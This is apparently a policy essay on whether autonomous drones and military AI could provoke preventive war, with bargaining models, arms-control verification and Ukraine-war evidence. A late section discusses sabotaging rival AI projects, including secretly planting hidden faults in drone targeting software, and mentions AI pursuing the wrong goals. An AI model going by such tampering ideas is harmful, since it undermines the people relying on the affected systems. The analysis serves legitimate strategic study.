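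Such a figure would imply a very large shift in the odds, and even a more cautious calculation gives a large one. If drones do three quarters of an army's damage and software triples their hits, total damage rises to two and a half times its previous level. By the formula above, that army's chance of beating a previously equal opponent would rise from 50 to 71 per cent, which could be enough to make a preventive war rational.

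The calculation assumes that each extra hit destroys another target. In Ukraine, soldiers already move in groups of two or three to avoid attracting attack. A unit that can send eight cheap drones after a truck will probably destroy it anyway, so better guidance saves the unit seven drones but may not help it destroy a second truck. The calculation also assumes that the enemy neither adapts nor acquires the same software.

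Cheap weapons have shifted the balance most clearly at sea. Ukraine, which has almost no conventional navy, used drone boats, aerial drones and missiles to disable or destroy about a third of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a zone of roughly 100 nautical miles off occupied Crimea that Russian warships now enter at serious risk. The boats rely heavily on the Starlink satellite network for control, so this success came mostly from remote control rather than autonomy. The boats weakened Russia's control of the sea but could not give Ukraine control of it.

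### Faster targeting and fewer soldiers at risk

Software that sifts satellite images and drone footage has cut the time Ukrainian commanders need to find and choose a target from days to minutes, according to Kostiuk and colleagues, though a person still makes the choice. An autonomous weapon would save the remaining time spent waiting for approval. That time matters a great deal against an incoming missile, which is why warships have had automatic modes for missile defence since at least the 1980s. It matters less against moving trucks and artillery that fires and drives away, though a delay of a few minutes can let them escape, and it matters little against a fixed target such as a bridge.

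Robots could also replace soldiers in the most dangerous jobs. Mukhina (2026), in *War's next tech leap*, reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, who built up Ukraine's drone force, has launched an "Army of Robots" to do this. A human operator in a protected position uses a tablet to aim the robotic machine gun pictured with the article. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes an assault without infantry, but notes that people steered the ground robots by remote control in an earlier operation in December 2024. Units typically have only two or three ground robots for every 30 soldiers.

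In the model, lower losses mainly reduce the cost of war (d) and have less effect on the chance of winning (p). They improve the chance of winning more when a country is running short of soldiers, because each soldier it saves can keep fighting. Ukraine cannot match Russia's manpower, so it gains more from robots in this respect than Russia does.

### The lesson of Nagorno-Karabakh

A lead in drones can give a much larger advantage against an opponent that has not prepared for them. In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days, after the conflict there had been largely frozen since a 1994 ceasefire. Azerbaijan's Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones found and bombed tanks, artillery and air defences. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon cites Azerbaijan as a state that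 adopted drones early and used them to help conquer territory.

The TB2 is remotely piloted, so the war is evidence about drones and only indirectly about autonomy. Azerbaijan also had a larger economy, Turkish support and years of rearmament behind it. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, a 2022 article by Calcara, Gilli and colleagues that examined this war among others, argues that drones are vulnerable to air defences and jamming, and need other forces to support them. The TB2 also had successes in the first months of the war in Ukraine, including against Russian columns advancing on Kyiv. But the advantage that had been decisive in 2020 did not remain so for long against a stronger opponent, and by 2025 small, cheap drones had taken over most of the fighting at the front.

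### What the main military powers have

Ukraine has the most experience with these weapons and has moved quickly. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting came into wide use on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range ones in spring 2026. Some models are close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (LB.ua, 2026) describes the Bumblebee, a drone from a company owned by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, which can recognise targets from a stored library and operate with or without a pilot.

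Russia has caught up with Ukraine in some areas. It apparently abandoned an automatic final approach on its Lancet drone before Ukraine got the feature working on cheap drones. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, June 2025) described the two countries as still racing to develop and deploy AI drones. Ukraine says that Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia less than a year later. Export controls did little to prevent this. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia does not sell the drones' minicomputer in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets.

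The United States has much more money but, so far, few cheap drones. By June 2026, the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 through its "drone dominance" programme, but manufacturers had shipped fewer than 3,000. Its new Autonomous Warfare Command has a target date of 1 October 2027 but needs legislation first (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Air Force wants about $1 billion in 2027 for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets it is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters (Host, 2026, *USAF's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*).

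Budget plans show how much American officials expect from these weapons. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon would consider giving up expensive conventional systems to protect drone spending if Congress refused it an extra $350 billion. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, but that increase also covers ships, munitions and missile defence, so it doesn't show how much would go to autonomy. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four responsible committees had marked up the spending proposal by August 2026.

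There is less public evidence about China. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and large uncrewed submarines at a parade in September 2025, but observers cannot judge from a parade how well the software works, and China has not fought a major war since 1979. Its clearest advantage is its industrial capacity. Russia and Ukraine both depend on Chinese chips, motors, magnets and batteries for their drones, although Ukraine had reduced the share of its drones that rely on Chinese components from nearly all to about 38 per cent by 2025. In a long war, China could probably expand production faster than the United States, at least at first.

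### What slows or shrinks the shift

A government that buys a better drone still needs factories to make it and people who know how to use it. Ukraine has $25 billion to $40 billion of arms-making capacity sitting idle for lack of money. The United States has the money but is only now building up low-cost production. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Ukrainians consider early training the war's biggest lesson, because nobody has found a way to shorten training. The American military did not announce new career paths for specialists in autonomous warfare until September 2026.

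Doctrine, or ideas about how to fight, may take longer still. Scharre argues that being first with a technology matters less than working out how best to use it, as with the tank and the aeroplane. The Senate committee complains that the American military has been slow to apply recent battlefield lessons to training and doctrine. The Australian Army Research Centre finds that countries are learning from the war in Ukraine in a fragmented way.

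The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences with adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Whether a state adopts an innovation depends on what it costs and on how much the armed forces must change to use it. The cost, which he calls financial intensity, is lower when civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Whether the armed forces can make the changes depends on organisational capital, roughly an organisation's ability to change. Young organisations that experiment and define their purpose broadly tend to have more of it.

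The theory predicts that cheap innovations that fit existing routines will spread quickly, while those that require deep reorganisation will spread slowly and may benefit newcomers at the expense of established powers. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, which was expensive and required such reorganisation, but the American and Japanese navies used it more effectively. States that cannot adopt an innovation can look for a countermeasure or an ally instead.

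Guidance software for small drones is cheap and requires little change from a unit that already flies them, so it has spread fast. Large swarms would be much more disruptive, because armies are organised into squads, platoons and companies partly to keep the number of people under each commander manageable. If one military learned to direct thousands of weapons at once, its rivals could not catch up just by buying minicomputers. Swarms have the greatest potential to shift power. They are likely to arrive more slowly than guidance software, but the first country to master them could stay ahead for longer.

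A country that copies a weapon can overtake the one that developed it. Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia saw the technology and increased production from November 2024. Countries can also learn how an enemy's weapons work by examining ones that fail. The minicomputer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was not encrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its code and the images it used to navigate.

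Jamming the pilot's link does not work against autonomous drones, but other countermeasures do. Ukrainian forces hang nets over supply roads. They also move at night, in bad weather or under trees, because Russian drones have trouble distinguishing targets in those conditions. Both armies also try to shoot drones down, increasingly with other drones. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that tactical lessons about drones and AI can go out of date within weeks. An advantage that lasts weeks is useful in a battle but gives a government little reason to start a preventive war.

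### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A rising state's new weapons threaten its neighbours most if they help it take territory. In his 2025 chapter, Fearon guesses that artificial general intelligence will help defenders more than attackers. He uses the term broadly enough to include present AI, and drones are part of his evidence. An attacker has to cross open ground and expose itself, so better surveillance and more accurate fire should hurt it more than a defender who can stay hidden. He adds that advanced cyberattacks may make any complicated operation less reliable, which would discourage attackers who need many things to go right.

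The war in Ukraine mostly supports Fearon's argument. Constant drone surveillance and the lack of air superiority on either side have made large armoured offensives unworkable for both armies. But attackers can also use drones to isolate the defenders in front of them, and Ukraine's advances in 2026 followed strikes on Russian supply lines, radars and command posts. Azerbaijan's victory is another example of drones helping the attacker. Fearon accepts that a state that obtained better targeting first might be able to seize territory in some places, and gives the example of China disabling American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Surprise matters in such a case because the attacker needs its advantage for only a few days or weeks.

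A shift towards defence would reassure a declining state that already holds what it wants. Northland could leave its troops in the valley and refuse Southland's later demands. A declining state that hoped to conquer something would be less reassured, and even purely defensive weapons can give such a state a motive for preventive war. If Taiwan were about to deploy large numbers of autonomous defensive weapons, a Chinese government determined to take the island would have a better chance before they arrived.

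### Whether software could make the jump faster

Past rearmament took years because each new ship or aircraft had to replace an old one, but software can change weapons that a country already has. CSIS describes Ukrainian companies developing guidance software that works on several types of drone, and the American programme for uncrewed jets buys software separately from aircraft so that the Air Force can upgrade the software quickly. A country could spend years building machines that need human pilots and then make thousands of them autonomous in a few days. Its rival would then face a sudden shift in power, which in the model is more dangerous than a gradual shift of the same size.

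Today's drones are not yet that interchangeable. The guidance systems Kostiuk and colleagues describe need an added camera and minicomputer, and engineers must tune them to a particular airframe, so soldiers cannot swap them at the front. This matters less for expendable drones, because a force that uses up millions of them a year is constantly buying new ones, which can have the hardware installed at the factory. Horowitz and colleagues quote an estimate that new Ukrainian products can go from prototype to the front within weeks.

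AI targeting took about a year to spread from short-range drones to longer-range ones in a country fighting for its survival. A software update could remove delays in changing the weapons themselves, but it cannot train commanders to use the new capability, make more ammunition or find hidden targets. Factories, training and doctrine would still limit the capability's value. A rival that had already built the machines and practised with them could face few other delays, and its jump in military power might take only months.

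### Likely size, speed and duration

When two capable militaries are both investing in autonomy, a lead in current guidance software probably shifts the chance of winning by less than 10 percentage points. For a 10-point shift, one side's strength relative to the other would have to grow by about half, and Ukraine's small territorial gains in 2026 suggest a much smaller shift. The shift could happen within one to three years. In wartime, the lead might last for months, or perhaps a year or two, before the rival copied or countered it. A shift of this size would seldom lead to a preventive war unless leaders expected the war to do very little damage.

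A country with poor air defences and little ability to adapt could lose 20 or 30 points to a rival that became good at using autonomous weapons, and might need years to recover. The war in Nagorno-Karabakh makes this plausible, although many other things contributed to its outcome. Cooperative swarms might produce an equally large shift even between strong powers. Nobody has used such a swarm in war, so the evidence cannot rule this out.

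These estimates are uncertain, and the first is probably too low for countries at peace. Russia and Ukraine copy each other quickly because they fight every day and recover each other's wrecked weapons. Rivals at peace don't learn about each other's weapons this way, so one of them could build a larger lead and keep it longer.

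## When rivals cannot see what the other is building

In the examples so far, Northland knew that Southland was building drones and when they would arrive. Real governments often have to guess. A state can hide a weapons programme, and a state without one may be unable to prove that it has none. Debs and Monteiro (2016) show in *Known Unknowns* how this uncertainty can lead a state to attack a rival that has no such programme.

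### The decision to arm in secret

The basic model covers two years. At the start, Southland decides whether to pay k for weapons that will arrive in the second year. Northland can't observe the decision, but it receives a signal, such as a satellite photograph or a spy's report, which reveals an existing programme with probability s and never gives a false alarm. Northland then either attacks or offers Southland a share of the valley. An attack stops any programme without conquering Southland, so the two countries bargain in the second year at the old odds.

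Arming is not worth its cost to Southland if

δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k.

Here w(1) is what Southland could expect from a war in the second year with the new weapons, and w(0) is what it could expect without them. Northland must offer Southland at least as much as Southland could get by fighting, so the weapons would improve Southland's deal by w(1) − w(0). As before, δ converts next year's gain into today's terms. If the converted gain is no larger than k, Southland does not arm, and even very poor intelligence on Northland's part would not cause a war.

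If the gain is larger than k, the outcome depends on what Northland would do about a programme it could see. Northland loses whatever Southland gains in the second year, so it compares that loss with what a war would destroy. If the war would destroy more, Northland tolerates the programme and Southland arms in the open. If the loss would be greater, Northland attacks any programme it detects, and Southland has no reason to start a visible one, because it would pay for weapons it never got to use.

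Perfect visibility therefore prevents war in this model. In the earlier example, Northland attacked even though it could see everything, because the drones would arrive whatever anyone did. Here Southland can decide whether to build them, and the threat of attack makes not building them its best choice.

Secrecy weakens the threat. A programme goes undetected with probability 1 − s, so Southland refrains only if

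(1 − s)δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k.

When detection is less reliable than this, neither government has a safe, predictable policy. If Northland were sure that Southland would not arm, it would never attack without evidence, so Southland could probably arm without being attacked. But if Northland were sure that Southland would arm, it would attack at once, and Southland would have wasted its money on the weapons. In equilibrium, Southland arms some of the time, and Northland sometimes attacks without evidence. These probabilities can describe each government's uncertainty about the other as well as deliberately random choices.

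In some of these attacks, Southland has built nothing. The signal never gives a false alarm, so every mistaken war in the model begins after Northland has looked for a programme and found none. Northland still cannot rule one out, because a well-hidden programme would look the same. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), American intelligence agencies reasoned in much this way about Iraq before the 2003 invasion.

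### How much better intelligence helps

Suppose again that the drones would raise Southland's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.6, that war destroys a tenth of the stakes, and that δ is 0.9. The valley yields 1 a year, so w(0) is 0.27 and w(1) is 0.54. Arming is then worth 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.243 to Southland. This is more than the 0.1 a war would destroy, so Northland would attack any programme it saw. If the drones cost Southland 0.08, Debs and Monteiro's formulas imply that Southland refrains from arming when Northland has at least a 67 per cent chance of detecting a programme.

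| Chance that Northland detects a programme | Chance that Southland arms | Chance that Northland attacks after seeing nothing | Overall chance of war | Share of wars in which Southland was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41% | 67% | 67% | 59% |
| 30% | 50% | 53% | 60% | 44% |
| 60% | 64% | 18% | 49% | 13% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no wars |

Better intelligence reduces both the chance of war and the share of wars that are mistakes. Most of the benefit comes at the threshold, where the chance of war drops from about 46 per cent to zero. The drop would be less abrupt in practice, because the model assumes that Southland knows exactly how good Northland's intelligence is. If Southland underestimated it, Southland might arm anyway and provoke an attack.

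Below the threshold, better intelligence makes Southland more likely to arm. After seeing nothing, Northland is willing to attack only if it still thinks the chance of a hidden programme is at least 41 per cent. Better intelligence makes finding nothing more reassuring, so Southland can arm more often before Northland's suspicion reaches that level. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) also conclude that better monitoring may encourage states to seek nuclear weapons.

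The cheaper the weapons are, the higher the chance of detection needed to deter a rival from building them. If the drones cost Southland 0.01 instead of 0.08, the chance Northland needs rises from 67 to 96 per cent. Extending the game beyond two years has a similar effect, because Southland pays for its weapons once and benefits from them every year afterwards. Even at the original price of 0.08, Northland would then need a 97 per cent chance of detection.

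In the longer game, Northland can also try to buy restraint by giving Southland more of the valley each year than it could win by fighting. Debs and Monteiro show that this may fail even if both states care a great deal about the future, because the payments give Northland a reason to attack and stop paying. If Northland has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a programme, for example, an extra 1.6 per cent of the valley's yield every year would be enough to keep Southland from arming. Northland is willing to pay that if an attack would set Southland back by six years or less, but would rather rely on force if the delay would be seven years or more.

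### What outsiders can see of an autonomous weapon

Satellites can photograph airfields and drone factories, and analysts can estimate production from deliveries of parts. But whether a drone chooses its own targets depends mainly on its software. A fleet of piloted drones may look exactly like an autonomous one, and Anduril's Altius drone could belong to either. Even an inspector who examined its code could not be sure that it would still run the same code the next day.

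Hardware sometimes gives a clue about whether a weapon is autonomous, such as the missing antenna on the Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian experts had the wreckage to examine, but a country at peace rarely does. It would also learn much less from a drone with both an antenna and a computer.

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI may also make weapons harder to distinguish from civilian machines. Most of the volume is about artificial general intelligence, but their chapter also covers today's AI and drones. Autonomous ships and aircraft do not need crew compartments or life-support systems, which used to help identify military versions. A cargo ship with AI navigation could take on missile launchers and still look like other cargo ships. Drones that monitor crops could do military reconnaissance after small adjustments. Vaynman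 and Volpe think such conversions could take hours instead of months.

That seems too fast for most civilian drones, which have no warheads, may not carry enough weight and would need guidance hardware tuned to the airframe. An army's own piloted drones are easier to convert because they already carry weapons and may have the necessary hardware. The army has also already bought them, so making them autonomous may cost little more than the software. In the model, this means that k and s are both low, and each makes hidden arming more tempting.

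However, a hidden change leads to war only if it is large enough. In the two-year example, Northland would not fight to prevent a shift of less than about 12 percentage points. A lead in current guidance software probably shifts the odds between capable militaries by less than 10 points, so Northland would tolerate such a lead, whether visible or hidden. This is only limited reassurance, because the threshold is lower in the longer game, where a successful attack can protect Northland for several years.

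Cooperative swarms could cause a much larger shift, but they would be harder to hide. A state would have to build thousands of drones and would probably want its units to practise with them outdoors. It would be more worrying if a state already had a large, well-trained force of piloted drones and needed only new software to operate them as a swarm. A rival could count every drone and watch every exercise and still not know whether the software existed.

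### Why inspections may not solve the problem

Southland could invite inspectors to check that it is not arming. Governments have a strong reason to make such arrangements, because an arms race, like a war, wastes resources that the two sides could have kept. Coe and Vaynman ask why these agreements are still so rare. A state can dispel fears of secret cheating, the usual explanation, by giving inspectors enough access. In their model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, even if cheating would bring a fast and decisive advantage and inspectors were not certain to catch it.

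A team that inspects the software in Southland's drones also learns where the drones are, how well Southland guards them and perhaps how to jam them. Northland cannot credibly promise not to use this information in a war. Coe and Vaynman therefore amend Debs and Monteiro's argument to say that hidden arming causes war only when the state that fears it cannot be trusted with the access needed to detect it.

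An agreement works only if inspectors get enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Suppose Southland will refrain from arming only if Northland has at least a 67 per cent chance of detecting a weapons programme, but any access that raises the chance above 50 per cent exposes enough of Southland's defences to make attacking attractive to Northland. No inspection scheme can then deter Southland from arming without tempting Northland to attack, even though both would be better off without the arms race.

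This trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to produce at many sites, or similar to things the agreement allows. It is also worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same places. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and look different from merchant ships, with cyber weapons. Autonomous weapons resemble both, since outsiders can count the hardware but cannot see the software. An agreement on the number of large drones might therefore need little inspection, while a ban on letting them choose targets would need a great deal.

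The history of arms control offers some support. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could count, but not their armies or air forces. Britain resisted the inspections that broader limits would have required because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The cases that Coe and Vaynman studied, including this one and the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off was therefore present in some very large arms races, though those races might have continued without it.

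Nuclear inspections have been easier to accept because civilian nuclear facilities are largely separate from the rest of a country's industry and armed forces. An inspector at a power station learns little about the army. Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI, by contrast, lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart and it is closely integrated into both the economy and the military. Inspectors need extensive access to know what they are looking at, and that access could reveal industrial secrets and weaknesses in many other weapons.

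The overlap between military and civilian technology may not be permanent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, which made them hard to tell apart. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos, while space rockets still stood above ground and used liquid fuel. The superpowers had moved the missiles to protect them from attack, and the clearer distinction was a side effect. It is less certain that states could deliberately separate military from civilian AI in a similar way, because software can't be identified from photographs as a silo can.

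Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better surveillance technology would help the United States and China agree to declare large AI training runs. Analysts who used AI to search the resulting records for violations could also use it to deduce a laboratory's schedule or a country's spare computing capacity. The inspected country would expect this and release less data. Its rival would then have more doubt and more reason to demand access, so better monitoring could make agreement harder.

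Large training runs require data centres, which are visible and use a lot of power. But targeting software that fits on a cheap minicomputer probably needs far less computing power to develop, so monitoring data centres would reveal little about it.

Governments also disagree about how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure was based on the science of detecting explosions. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection.

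### When uncertainty keeps the peace

Uncertainty can make war more likely, but it can also give a declining state a reason to wait. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know how power will shift. In its model, states estimate the shift from their own and their rivals' past and present strength, and keep updating the estimate. Commitment problems still cause wars, but less often than in the standard models.

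Doubt about whether the drones would work weakened Northland's motive to attack in an earlier example, and doubt about whether they exist weakens it further. In the two-year example, Northland attacks only if it sees at least a 41 per cent chance of facing working drones. If it thought there was a 60 per cent chance that the programme existed and a 60 per cent chance that the drones would work if they exist, it would put the combined chance at 36 per cent and wait. Both doubts are reasonable for autonomous weapons, because outsiders do not know whether the software exists, and even its developers may not know how it will perform in battle.

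Waiting also gives a state time to learn more. In their 2016 model, Bas and Coe apply the watch-and-wait strategy from their earlier work to nuclear programmes that a rival can see only imperfectly. The watching state may then attack because it wrongly concludes that a bomb is near. Bas and Coe report that the record of nuclear programmes fits this pattern better than earlier theories suggested.

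A nuclear programme has recognisable stages, such as producing enough material for a bomb. But autonomy improves through many small software updates, and no single one marks the moment when a drone fleet becomes decisively better. A state waiting for a clear warning before attacking might never receive it, which would be good for peace but could leave that state much weaker.

Political uncertainty may even help rivals reach agreements. Vaynman argues in a book on arms control that leadership changes or social unrest can make rivals more willing to try. States that had relied on informal understandings may add a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while states that had expected to be deceived may risk an agreement with intensive verification.

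Uncertainty can calm or provoke a state, depending on what it would otherwise believe. If Northland would otherwise be sure that Southland was going to have working drones, any doubt makes an attack less attractive. But if it would otherwise think Southland harmless, suspecting a secret programme makes an attack more attractive. The secrecy of military software can therefore restrain one rival and alarm another, even when both see the same evidence.

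### Whether ambiguity or speed is more dangerous

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time in the development of AGI is the ambiguous period before it arrives. In her chapter of a volume she wrote with colleagues, she writes that states will not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or what would provoke them. They may assume the worst and decide it is better to fight now than face a stronger enemy later. A quick transition would shorten this period, provided that governments could follow each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. She also expects AGI itself to help leaders predict how rivals will react.

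Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous. Companies and governments in a race have less time to test their systems, and a rival's position can change before diplomats can respond. A state that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel compelled to strike, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but it would be preventive if the rival were not about to attack.

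Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long period of ambiguity. Brundage predicted in 2025 that AI would do almost all valuable computer-based work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. They also draw different lessons from the Cold War. Kreps attributes the crises of 1945 to 1962 largely to the superpowers' uncertainty about each other, while Brundage stresses that the superpowers later had decades to develop stable deterrence. The first Soviet atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and long-range missiles also arrived between 1945 and 1962, so we can't tell from that period whether uncertainty or rapid change did more harm.

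For autonomous weapons, the two dangers are hard to separate, because a fast programme is also easier to hide. Suppose Northland has a 10 per cent chance each month of discovering a secret programme. It would have a 92 per cent chance of discovering one that took two years, but only a 27 per cent chance of discovering one that took three months. The programme would have to take at least 11 months for the chance of discovery to reach the 67 per cent needed to deter Southland in the two-year example. A faster programme shortens the time Northland must live with its suspicions, but also makes them more reasonable.

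Kreps's case for speed depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. Commercial AI companies are more likely than armies to meet that condition, because they publish test results to attract customers. An army that published how well its drones could find targets might reassure a rival that had feared worse, but it would also help that rival design decoys. Faster development of military software would therefore probably come without the openness that is supposed to make it safe.

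## Whether a preventive attack would work and what it would cost

A government that discovers a rival's weapons programme in time must still judge whether an attack could stop it. In the basic model this is easy to judge, because the winner of a war takes the valley and keeps it forever. A real government would more often consider a limited strike on the factories, computers or supplies behind the new weapons. Such a strike can only delay the programme, because the rival can start again, so it makes sense only if the benefit of the delay outweighs the attacker's losses and expense.

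### What an attack could destroy

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of the American research organisation RAND lists targets a state might attack to hold back a rival's AI, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, plants that build AI into products, AI models and the people who work on them. Mueller is mostly concerned with artificial general intelligence, but he notes that Russia, Ukraine and Israel have recently acted against their enemies' efforts to obtain powerful conventional weapons.

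Factories are the most obvious target for a state that fears autonomous weapons. Uncrewed jets and large robotic submarines need specialised plants, and a country may have only one or two such plants. Smaller drones can come from many small workshops, which are harder to find and quicker to replace. Russia and Ukraine both greatly increased drone production during their war. Attacks on industry may have slowed that growth but did not prevent it.

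Computing is a less promising target, because simple targeting software probably needs little computing power and the finished product is a file that anyone can copy. Suppose Southland stores ten copies in separate places and needs only one to survive. If Northland has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each copy, it has only a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all. If Northland attacked ten factories with the same odds, it would destroy nine on average, which would cripple production.

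Secretly tampering with software might do more harm than deleting it. If Southland suspected that Northland had planted hidden faults in the targeting software of Southland's drones, it would have to check every version before trusting the drones in battle. But a clean copy or a thorough test would end the delay, and Southland could fly the drones by remote control in the meantime.

Supply chains have narrower bottlenecks, since many drones depend on chips, motors and batteries from a few suppliers, often in other countries. Northland could not bomb a Chinese battery plant to weaken Southland without attacking China. It could ask China to stop the sales, but export controls did not keep Nvidia's minicomputers out of Russian drones.

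An attack on factories would also do little to prevent the fastest kind of shift. If Southland already owns thousands of piloted drones and needs only a software update to make them autonomous, bombing the factories would be too late. Northland would have to destroy the drones themselves at bases all over the country, and that would be hard to distinguish from the start of a full-scale war.

### How long the delay must last

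The earlier example gives a rough idea of what a delay is worth to Northland. Once the drones are in service, the largest share of the valley that Northland can keep by bargaining falls from 73 to 46 per cent, so it loses 27 per cent of the valley's benefits each year. If the drones arrive next year and δ is 0.9, the present value of those losses is 2.43 times the valley's yearly benefits. A strike that only postpones the drones would prevent part of this loss.

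| Delay to Southland's drones | Value to Northland, in years of the valley's benefits | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.24 | 10% |
| 3 years | 0.66 | 27% |
| 6 years | 1.14 | 47% |
| 10 years | 1.58 | 65% |

A strike that gains Northland three years is worthwhile only if Northland's losses from it are worth less than about eight months of the valley's benefits. Those losses include destroyed aircraft and the harm from Southland's retaliation and any sanctions by other countries.

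Northland could strike again whenever Southland rebuilt. If each strike delayed Southland by a year and cost less than 0.24, Northland could in theory keep striking indefinitely. But Southland would learn to scatter, hide and defend its factories, so later strikes would probably cause shorter delays and cost more. A delay is more useful if Northland expects something to change before it ends, such as the arrival of its own drones or a friendlier government in Southland.

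### Sabotage between AI powers

Most writing about AI and preventive attacks is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that fear of sabotage would hold both sides back. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea against its critics and argues that the right safeguards could turn the impulse towards sabotage into stable deterrence.

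Under the proposal, states would escalate from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the case in which the United States leads and China fears falling behind. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60 per cent chance that China would do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives the whole argument about a 25 per cent chance of being right. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how an argument can be unlikely overall even when each step is plausible.

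Critics doubt both that states could tell when to attack and that attacks would work. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that AI improves gradually, so a country can keep advancing without crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as the line. That line may already be blurring, since *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. A state could demand inspections under threat of attack, but MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is believable only if the state can already see what its rival is doing.

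MIRI expects sabotage to delay an AI project but not stop it, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have. The essay's author has taken part in or studied tabletop exercises in which the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and has not yet seen one in which this halted development. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. Delaney gives the opposing argument that the computing power behind advanced AI is currently very concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and that protecting it would slow the leader down.

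Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race to AGI as a game and concludes that accumulating risks, such as misuse of AI or AI that pursues the wrong goals, could create conditions for rivals to cooperate in limiting its spread.

MAIM applies poorly to autonomous weapons. It assumes that an AI project relies on a few large data centres whose loss would set it back, and that the project promises an advantage so great that a state would risk war to deny it to a rival. Drone production is easier to disperse, and a lead in drones seldom threatens to leave a great power helpless.

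### The RAND framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) also studies AGI, but its framework is easier to transfer to autonomous weapons because it draws on the general theory of preventive war, including work by Fearon, Bas and Coe, and Debs and Monteiro. As quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), the framework has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of an attack, its cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

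Burdette and Demelash think an attack on an AGI project is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to develop it. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight. By this measure, current autonomous weapons give a weak motive for attack, because one capable military's lead over another is probably small and short-lived. A poorly defended country has a stronger motive.

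To make an attack on AGI development less effective, RAND advises spreading computing across protected data centres with spare capacity. Makers of small drones can spread out their production in a similar way, and more cheaply. Large uncrewed jets and submarines are more vulnerable, and they may matter more than small drones in a war across the Pacific.

The attacker's losses are the hardest factor to estimate because they depend largely on how the victim responds. A state that destroys a drone factory may lose little in the attack itself but a great deal in the war that follows. These losses are therefore likely to vary more between pairs of rivals than between kinds of weapon.

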